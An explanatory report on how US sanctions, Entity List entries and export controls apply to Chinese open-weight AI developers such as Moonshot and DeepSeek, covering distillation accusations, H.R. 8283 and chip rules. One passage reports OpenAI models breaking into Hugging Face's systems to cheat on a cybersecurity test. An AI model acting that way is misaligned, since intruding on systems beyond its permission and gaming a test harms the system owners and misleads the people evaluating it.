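# Sanctions and Entity Listings Against Foreign AI Model Developers

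## Model developers, downloadable weights and the kinds of sanctions

Sanctions and entity listings are government orders that restrict dealings with named foreign companies. The United States has long used them against banks, shipping lines and makers of weapons and chips. More recently, its officials have turned to companies, most of them Chinese, that train artificial intelligence models and publish them for anyone to download. An order can restrict dealings with such a company, but it is much less clear that it can limit the spread of models the company has already published.

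On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model yet built, strong at coding and cheaper than its American rivals. Five days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox Business that the administration would examine prominent Chinese models for signs that their makers had stolen from American firms. If they had, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft" (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He was referring to large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge.

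When Bessent made his threat, K3 could not yet be downloaded. Moonshot was selling access to it on its own servers, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a release page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed 27 July as the release date for the downloadable model. The company released it on that date, six days after the threat. Bessent's complaint was about how Moonshot had trained K3 and gave the company no reason to hold the model back, so the release is not much evidence of defiance.

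A broader idea was also in the air that week, and it did not last. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban leading Chinese models altogether. According to its sources, officials had drawn up four lesser plans in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI labs to a trade blacklist;
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models;
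- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Colleagues wary of regulation blocked all four. SiliconANGLE wrote that by the next day unnamed officials had distanced themselves from the report of a general ban. The New York Times later gave a fuller account, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. According to that account, Bessent, the Commerce Secretary and the White House chief of staff debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, then backed off for the time being after an outcry from Silicon Valley. So the disavowal probably described the outcome more accurately than the discussion. Axios' *What Trump's AI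 framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House's AI framework left open models alone. The treatment of Chinese developers remained a separate, unsettled matter.

### What a developer hands over

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. Anyone who has the weights, a fairly short program to run them and a powerful enough computer can compute the model's answer to a question.

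K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter, so the model fits on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive.

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes that file. The developer, here Moonshot, uploads it to a host. Some hosts, like Hugging Face, store models for the public to download. Others run the model on their own machines and charge for its use. On the day of K3's release, Willison found seven providers selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's prices. Users can either pay one of these hosts or download the file and run it privately.

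Users can also alter a downloaded model by training it further on new material. The derived model may carry a different name and reach people who have never heard of the original developer. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that created the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

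A downloaded copy of a model can run without an account, an activation key or any further contact with its maker's servers in Beijing. That same July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the safety filters on leading American models got in the way because the work involved real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model worked even though the Commerce Department had put Z.ai, under its earlier name of Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

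Every additional chip has to be manufactured and shipped, so a buyer who wants more must go back to the supplier. A government that controls the supplier, or the machines the supplier depends on, can cut off the supply. Model weights are expensive to develop, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can supply others.

A phone app is closer to weights, since people download it too. But most people get apps through one of two stores, and most apps depend on the company's servers and regular updates. New users struggle to find an app once the stores drop it, and the app stops working for existing users if the servers shut down.

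Users of a paid online model send their questions to the developer's computers and never receive the model itself, so the developer can refuse one customer or all of them at any moment. Nusca reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions in the first days of K3 because demand was so high. Such a pause does not affect anyone running a downloaded copy.

K3's size limits how independent its users can be of its maker, and this matters for sanctions. The weights alone fill the memory of six Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which are among the most powerful on the market and have 288 gigabytes each. Few individuals own such a machine, so most people will use K3 through a host. Hosts are companies with addresses, bank accounts and lawyers, which makes them easier to reach with sanctions than individual users.

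Moonshot has also kept legal control over larger hosts. Willison noted that the K3 licence requires any business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Hobbyists and small firms need no such agreement. The requirement is only contractual, and the downloaded model will run without an agreement. But a big American cloud company cannot lawfully sell K3 without dealing with Moonshot directly, and sanctions are good at stopping such dealings.

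A measure that came too late to affect K3 could still affect its successor. This matters because a downloaded copy stays as it was on the day of release, while competing models improve every few months.

### The instruments and whom they bind

People use "sanctions" loosely for several tools that belong to different departments and work in different ways. These tools also differ in who has to obey them.

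A primary sanction applies to the sanctioning country's own citizens and companies, and to transactions with some link to that country. If the US Treasury sanctions a foreign web-design firm, a bakery in Ohio that pays the firm to build its website breaks American law, and so does the Ohio bank that knowingly sends the money.

A secondary sanction is a threat against foreigners whose dealings have no American link. Suppose a bakery in Istanbul hires web designers who are under US sanctions and pays them in lira through a Turkish bank. American law does not forbid this, but the US government can warn the bank that it will lose its accounts with American banks if it keeps handling the designers' money. Access to the dollar is worth far more to most banks than one customer, so the warning tends to work even though the US government has no authority to order the bank to stop.

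A primary sanction on Moonshot would restrict an American cloud company's dealings with the developer but leave a host in Singapore free to keep working with it. A secondary sanction could deter the Singaporean host too. Neither would give anyone a way to find and delete a copy of the weights on a student's hard drive.

Three instruments come up most often:

- The **Entity List** is the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence.
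- An **asset freeze** is a Treasury measure that blocks a party's property within American reach and bars Americans from dealing with it.
- A **use ban** forbids certain people or agencies to buy or run a company's products.

The US government used all three in the autumn of 2026. In November the Commerce Department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related or neighbouring firms to the Entity List, citing a risk that advanced chips would pass through them to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that the department requires a licence for every item under its export rules and will presume that applications should be denied. In October the government had sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer in a case of alleged intellectual property theft, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions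 on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions, reproduced the terms for one target, a Beijing venture fund. They block all its property and prohibit all transactions with it except the import of goods.

The use ban applied to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security told 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology.

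The Entity List restricts what others may send to a listed company. It contains no general rule against receiving something from that company, which is what an American does when downloading a file from a listed developer. Axios got this direction wrong when it wrote that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to their models without a licence. The Express Tribune (2026) correctly described the list as restricting access to US technology. A listing may still scare American companies away from a developer's models, but the list itself would not require them to stay away.

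### Four aims

Arguments for acting against Chinese developers often conflate several purposes. For example, Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) gave preventing a crippling cybersecurity incident and preserving America's lead as the reasons for a possible ban. A measure can achieve one of these goals without advancing the other, so each measure has to be judged against the aim it is meant to serve. Four aims need to be distinguished.

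**Punishing distillation** was Bessent's stated aim. The administration says it supports open models and ordinary distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it objects to distillation on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts and evasion of access controls. On this view, a developer that copied an American model would deserve the same penalty whether or not it released the resulting model. The measure succeeds if developers stop copying or if copying is no longer worthwhile. Success might change less than its supporters hope. According to Uren, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubt that distillation explains most of what the best Chinese models can do. If they are right, a developer that stopped distilling American models this way would still produce strong models and could still publish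 them.

One aim of sanctions is to slow a developer by denying it the chips, money or services it needs for its next model, whether or not it has stolen anything. Supply measures can plausibly do this. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that pressure from the Commerce Department and American AI companies was closing off methods Chinese developers had long relied on. The measures succeed if the developer's later models are delayed or weaker than they otherwise would have been. Nobody can observe that directly, and even indirect evidence takes months to appear.

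How much protection domestic users need depends on how they use the model. When people type into a Chinese company's app, the text goes to that company, and the stated ground for the DeepSeek order was the fear that federal data would end up in China. Running the weights on a private machine sends the company nothing, which was one of the attractions for Hugging Face, but the weights could still contain a hidden flaw or backdoor. A use ban addresses both dangers for the people it covers. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that the DeepSeek order covers federal agencies but not private computers.

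**Limiting worldwide spread.** The concern is that a capable model could help anyone in the world break into computer systems or do other serious harm. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but Uren cited research from May 2026 showing that people can strip those safeguards from open weights quickly and easily. He also cited an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. A joint British and American evaluation found K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, Axios reported. Still, if the gap stays at a few months, open-weight models will soon have the abilities that worry officials in today's closed models.

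Action against a company serves this last aim least well. The danger comes from the weights themselves, and an equally capable open-weight model from an American developer that had done nothing wrong would pose it too. Timing is also a problem, because the weights can be kept private only before release, while one company holds them and can be influenced. China's government is best placed to influence Moonshot, and it was reportedly considering export controls on open-weight models that same month, according to Uren. American sanctions could at most give the company a reason to hold back, and only if the US government penalised publication itself. In July 2026 the US government instead praised open models and threatened Moonshot over how the company had trained one.

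## How a developer comes to be listed

Bessent's threat against Moonshot had no legal effect. A foreign company goes onto the Entity List only after officials from several departments vote to add it and the Commerce Department publishes the entry. The officials voted to add DeepSeek in 2025, but by June 2026 Commerce had not published the entry, for reasons that had little to do with the evidence against the company.

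### The accusations

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through false accounts, helping China's military and intelligence services, and obtaining American chips illegally. DeepSeek has been accused of all three.

The public evidence on military ties and chips is thin. *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail, cites a senior State Department official who said in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The story names neither the official nor the shell companies. The proof may well be classified, in which case outsiders cannot judge it.

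There is more documentation of distillation, though much of it comes from the companies that consider themselves the victims. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had run a campaign to extract Claude's capabilities. OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says Google has also disclosed such campaigns, and names Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, among the labs involved.

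A developer in China often cannot open an account with these American companies under its own name, because their terms exclude it. So it buys access from middlemen who hold accounts elsewhere, sends large numbers of questions through them and trains its own model on the answers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the company was closing "millions of accounts per week" that helped with this. That figure covers only the accounts Anthropic closed, and doesn't show how many answers any particular lab obtained or how much they improved its models.

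The White House made the same accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The administration promised to share information about the attackers with American companies and to help them build defences, but it promised only to "explore a range of measures" to punish the attackers. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

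After K3 appeared, the accusations became more specific. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 July that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, an Anthropic model, to build K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A watermark of this kind is a telltale pattern in a model's answers that a second model can pick up by training on them. It would be good evidence that a Chinese model had learned from American output, but weaker evidence of fraud, because the web is full of text generated with American models and any developer that trains on the web takes some of it in.

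Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory on 8 September about distillation tactics they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six Chinese AI firms named. The backing of intelligence and law enforcement agencies gives the accusation some weight, but an advisory carries no penalty.

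Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right about the technique. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions, writes that every AI lab uses it, often on its own models, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. But the American complaint is about false accounts and evasion, which the Chinese defence does not address.

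How much the copying matters is also disputed. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Fedasiuk is closer to the second view. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. He also credits Moonshot with developing its own method for making many AI agents work together. He thinks stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

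Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. By those figures, copying saves the Chinese labs roughly six to nine months. Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But even if the estimate is right and a listing ended all such copying, an equally capable Chinese open-weight model would probably arrive no more than a year later than it otherwise would have.

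### The committee that votes

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies belong on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

The committee's standard of proof is much lower than a criminal court's. Under Commerce's Export Administration Regulations, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Commerce used the second ground for Megaspeed and its neighbours, and Bot Mutiny pointed out that the published rule does not say any chips had been diverted.

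The committee also does not have to make its evidence public. Just Security notes that listings rest on undisclosed records, often including classified intelligence, which are legally strong but hard for outsiders to assess.

The committee could list a developer for distillation without any new law, because "national security or foreign policy interests" is broad enough to cover it. Just Security favours listing developers first, then freezing their assets if necessary.

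### A bill against model theft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would require the government to investigate distillation and put some of the results to a committee vote. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026. According to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 a week later, so some details of the original text may have changed.

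That text defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breach terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build another model.

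Any one of these is enough, and there is no minimum scale. A foreign startup that opens an account under its own name, pays its bills and uses a few thousand answers to improve a small model has carried out an attack under the bill if the account's terms forbid that use. The bill's "entities of concern" include companies based in China or Russia and any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so a firm in Toronto could qualify.

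Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from circumstances such as its volume and timing, a focus on particular capabilities, coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule.

The bill would then set the following process in motion:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State completes an assessment of who has carried out attacks and who has supplied the false accounts.
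2. Within 210 days, the Secretary of Commerce reports the findings to Congress and then updates them every year for three years. The report is unclassified but may have a classified annex.
3. The State Department publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it finds to have carried out or directed attacks in the past year. Being named brings no restrictions by itself.
4. Also within 210 days, the End-User Review Committee decides by majority vote whether to recommend attackers, account suppliers and their majority-owned affiliates for the Entity List.
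5. The President may freeze the assets of any entity that the assessments identify, but does not have to.

As introduced, the bill requires a vote only for attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, so Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable would not by itself force one. It could still put the company on the public list and expose it to an asset freeze, and the committee could still list Moonshot under its existing powers. The bill also allows about seven months for the report and the vote. If it had become law on the last day of 2026, both would have been due at the end of July 2027, a year after K3 became available for anyone to download.

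The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and that penalties would affect "very few additional people and entities". No step in the process depends on whether the copier publishes its model's weights.

### Is the bill too broad?

The most serious objection is that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese outlet, describes critics' worry that these are private contracts that differ from company to company and can change often. The article recommends a narrower definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, along with explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

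Supporters reply that the bill already protects legitimate work. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, stresses that distillation with the owner's approval remains lawful. This is true and helps researchers who have approval, but it does little to answer the critics' objection that American companies would decide who has it. A company could tighten its terms in April so that a customer's ordinary practice in March would now count as an attack.

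The narrower definition looks better. It would still cover what officials say Moonshot and DeepSeek did, and leave ordinary breaches of contract to the civil courts. It also fits Fedasiuk's advice to sanction industrial-scale fraud, not the technique itself. But fraud can be harder to prove when a developer buys access through middlemen and says it never asked how they opened the accounts.

Critics also find the evidence rules too weak. 何 warns that the public list could depend too heavily on what AI companies disclose, with no independent check, and recommends publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Just Security argues nearly the opposite, that the debate already relies on disclosures by the targeted companies and an official assessment would give Congress and the public a better record. The assessment could also establish how much each lab depends on distillation, which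 nobody outside the labs can currently tell.

An official assessment would be an improvement, but the text as introduced weakens it. The State Department may not publish a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so an American company could accuse a rival and keep its logs out of public view. The text also includes no procedure for a company to contest its listing. The rule on inferring purpose could mislead, because a firm that uses an American model heavily for coding while building its own product may produce much the same pattern of queries as one copying the model. A short public summary for each entry would partly address these problems with little risk to security, since the report to Congress is supposed to be unclassified anyway.

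Just Security reports that American industry groups worry about compliance burdens on cloud providers, and it calls this concern legitimate. It recommends that the government issue licences and allow time to wind down existing dealings.

### Stalled in Congress

Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which regularly carries smaller measures into law. In June, FDD Action (2026) called for including it along with several bills on chip exports. The House passed its version of the act by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Huizenga got an amendment into that version, but the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes it as being about missile technology transfers to Australia and Britain.

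In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's defence bill with a Senate committee's version. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283, so that bill had not become law seven months after its introduction. It is uncertain whether the final defence act will include H.R. 8283.

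In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reported in October on a milder proposal, a bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, help American companies counter distillation. One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Such guidance could make copying harder without requiring a decision about whether to punish a Chinese company.

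### The entry Commerce did not publish

According to the Reuters story in Malay Mail, the End-User Review Committee approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but Commerce then held the entries back. Committee approval normally precedes a listing and does not replace it (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

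Sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the list, had avoided adding Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating trade tensions with Beijing. China can retaliate by hurting American defence, car and chip companies, because it dominates the supply of the rare earth minerals they need.

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, according to Koren and Spicher (2026) in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. The rule covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone, and China retaliated. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan in October, the department suspended the rule for a year and paused export-control actions affecting China.

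By one count, Commerce added to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. Between October 2025 and 26 June 2026 it made no additions, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions in that time.

By November 2026 Commerce was adding companies again, but the batch of seven that included Megaspeed did not include DeepSeek. All seven were in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, although CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) identified one as an Alibaba subsidiary. Hansen was still calling for listings against the Chinese labs that month, and by early December there was no public sign that Commerce had published DeepSeek's entry. The truce did not protect every Chinese company, as the October sanctions over alleged theft from Google had shown.

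A withheld listing might be useful as leverage. Just Security argues, in defence of H.R. 8283's optional asset freeze, that a president who can delay a sanction, or make it depend on the target's behaviour, has something to bargain with. The government could spare Chinese labs that stopped their campaigns and made verifiable commitments, which an automatic sanction would not allow.

I would expect this to work only if the developer knows about the threat and believes that its own behaviour will decide the outcome.

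DeepSeek had little reason to believe that its decision to stop or continue distilling would affect whether it was listed. The committee's approval of the entry was secret until Reuters reported it in June 2026. Kessler was holding the entry back to protect relations with Beijing, which DeepSeek does not control, so changing its conduct would have made no difference while the truce lasted.

The delay may still have won concessions from China's government, such as steadier supplies of rare earths. But it gives Washington leverage over trade while reducing its leverage over developers. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Reports in June that Washington had shelved more than 100 approved listings gave Moonshot's managers good reason to discount Bessent's threat in July.

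The harm from delaying a listing also varies by company. American suppliers have all heard of DeepSeek and can be cautious without a listing. Without a published entry, though, they may have no warning about the Chinese companies that, according to one of Reuters' sources, the committee had picked out for supplying Russian drones recovered in Poland.

Commerce could repair some of the damage quickly by publishing the entry for DeepSeek, since the committee has already voted on it. H.R. 8283, as introduced, would not require this, because it sets a deadline for the committee's vote but not for publishing the entry.

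## What an Entity List entry forbids

If Commerce published DeepSeek's entry, the legal duties would fall on DeepSeek's suppliers. They would need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that administers the list, before sending the company anything the entry covers. The Export Administration Regulations define what counts as "sending" and which things count. Under those rules, a listing hardly affects open weights.

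### What the regulations cover

The regulations deal in "items", which can be goods, software or technology, meaning technical know-how. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item generally falls under them if it is:

- in the United States;
- of American origin, wherever it is now;
- foreign-made, but with controlled American content above a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent for shipments to China;
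- foreign-made with certain American technology, software or equipment.

An item can be covered by the regulations without needing a licence. For example, a company can ship an ordinary American office printer, which is covered, to most Chinese buyers without one. If the buyer's Entity List entry covers all items, as Megaspeed's does, the company needs a licence for the printer too.

The licence requirement applies to three kinds of movement. Suppose a server goes from California to Singapore, then to Shanghai, and then from one Shanghai company to another. The first movement is an export, the second a reexport and the third an in-country transfer. The supplier needs a licence for any of them if a listed company is the buyer, the end user or a middleman. Electronic transmission also counts, so emailing an unpublished program to Beijing is an export, as is posting a hard drive that contains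 it.

A listing can also affect products the developer already has. An American firm that sold it software before the listing needs a licence afterwards to send a new software key or renew an old one, though downloaded model weights don't require a key.

Each entry also states how officials will review licence applications. A presumption of denial means they will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A developer whose own entry carried a presumption of denial would probably not benefit from that change.

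A listing adds less on advanced chips than the public debate suggests. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note on guidance issued in June, explains that exporters already need a licence to send such chips anywhere outside the United States to a company headquartered in China. That requirement covers Moonshot and DeepSeek whether or not they are listed. A listing would mostly add restrictions on standard servers, network equipment, commercial software and unpublished technical help.

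Suppliers have reason to be careful even with these ordinary items. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from Entity List violations.

### Goods made abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends American control to many of the foreign-made products an AI developer needs, even some that contain no American parts. It applies when a foreign item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese company's design can fall under the regulations because the machines that made it were built using American technology, even if the chip never enters the United States.

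The foreign direct product rule has several versions. The one for advanced AI chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world, whether or not the customer is on the Entity List. Other versions apply only if Commerce attaches a particular footnote to the customer's entry, as it did with Huawei. An entry without such a footnote leaves many foreign-made goods outside American control.

A footnote 4 entry is the kind most likely to matter to an AI developer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS applied footnote 4 to two Chinese companies developing advanced chips and to their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to send chips to any of the 13.

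The footnote also applies further up the supply chain. A South Korean company may need an American licence to sell memory chips to an unlisted assembler if it knows the chips will go into servers that a footnote 4 developer has ordered. That could seriously hinder a developer trying to build up its own hardware.

### Why a download is not an export to the developer

The licence requirement applies only if the listed company receives something. When an engineer in Chicago downloads Moonshot's K3 from Hugging Face, an American host sends the file to an American user, and Moonshot receives nothing. The regulations expressly exclude transfers of software within the United States to anyone who is not a foreign person. If the engineer downloaded the file directly from a server in Beijing, that would be an import, not an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

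The legal position is less obvious when the file leaves the United States again, for example when the engineer's employer copies K3 to its office in Frankfurt or Hugging Face serves the file to a user in Brazil. A second protection, the published-information exclusion, applies in these cases.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to the public is enough, regardless of the author's nationality or whether the author is on the Entity List.

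K3's licence requires large hosts to get Moonshot's agreement before they use the model commercially. This probably restricts commercial use rather than dissemination, since anybody can still obtain the file, but there is a little room for argument. A developer that released weights only to approved applicants, or forbade them to pass on copies, would have a much weaker claim to the exclusion.

The exclusion also benefits listed companies. If DeepSeek were listed, it could still download American open-weight models, research papers and public code, because none of them would be covered items. But a listing can cut a developer off from an American supplier's private help.

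BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, as do files for making firearms that are posted online in a form ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. The firearms exception is the more interesting precedent because model weights are also files that a machine can use directly. BIS could try to write a similar exception for dangerous models, but it would restrict only people who send the file from the United States or otherwise handle it under American jurisdiction. An unrelated host in another country could keep offering a Chinese model. The exception would also apply to the file regardless of who made it, so BIS would not need to list the developer.

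### The short life of the rule on closed weights

The United States once had an export control specifically on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, added one for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private, and a dual-use model has both civilian and military uses.

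The control could apply to models trained abroad. It used a version of the foreign direct product rule that treated the computers training a model as a plant and the weights as its product, so weights trained on controlled advanced chips fell under American rules. It also covered further-trained or compressed versions of those weights. In principle, a Chinese company that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Beijing.

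Published weights were exempt for two reasons. The new category covered only closed models, and the regulations exclude published technology whatever its category or origin. A developer free to publish its model could therefore escape the control by doing so, which gave it, if anything, a small reason to release the weights. The rule was meant to keep the most advanced closed models out of hostile hands, and it was badly suited to limiting the spread of open ones.

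The control had almost no practical effect. The rule became effective on 13 January 2025, with compliance generally due from 15 May, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text on weights was still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, also deleted the export classification for model weights.

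The Entity List may now matter more for closed weights. The closed weights of an American model have no export-control category of their own, so they probably fall into the residual class for ordinary commercial goods, which need no licence for most buyers. Sending the weights to a listed developer would require a licence. Few American companies are likely to try, because they guard their weights closely for commercial reasons.

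### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on someone else's, and for years American export law barely addressed this. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. The chips stay in the data centre and the customer receives only the results, so no covered item moves. BIS applied similar reasoning to software running on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

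Congress has tried to amend the export control law of 2018, which does not explicitly address remote access, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) pointed out. McCormick, a Republican, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025. The House passed its version by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

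The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a covered item over a network. It would not restrict anyone immediately. The law firm Freshfields notes that the bill names no countries or items and leaves BIS to decide what to control. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. In late June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

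BIS itself narrowed the gap in November by regulating the chips instead of the rental. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company headquartered in China. This applies even if that company is not on the Entity List. Officials will review applications case by case.

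Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Those already doing so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

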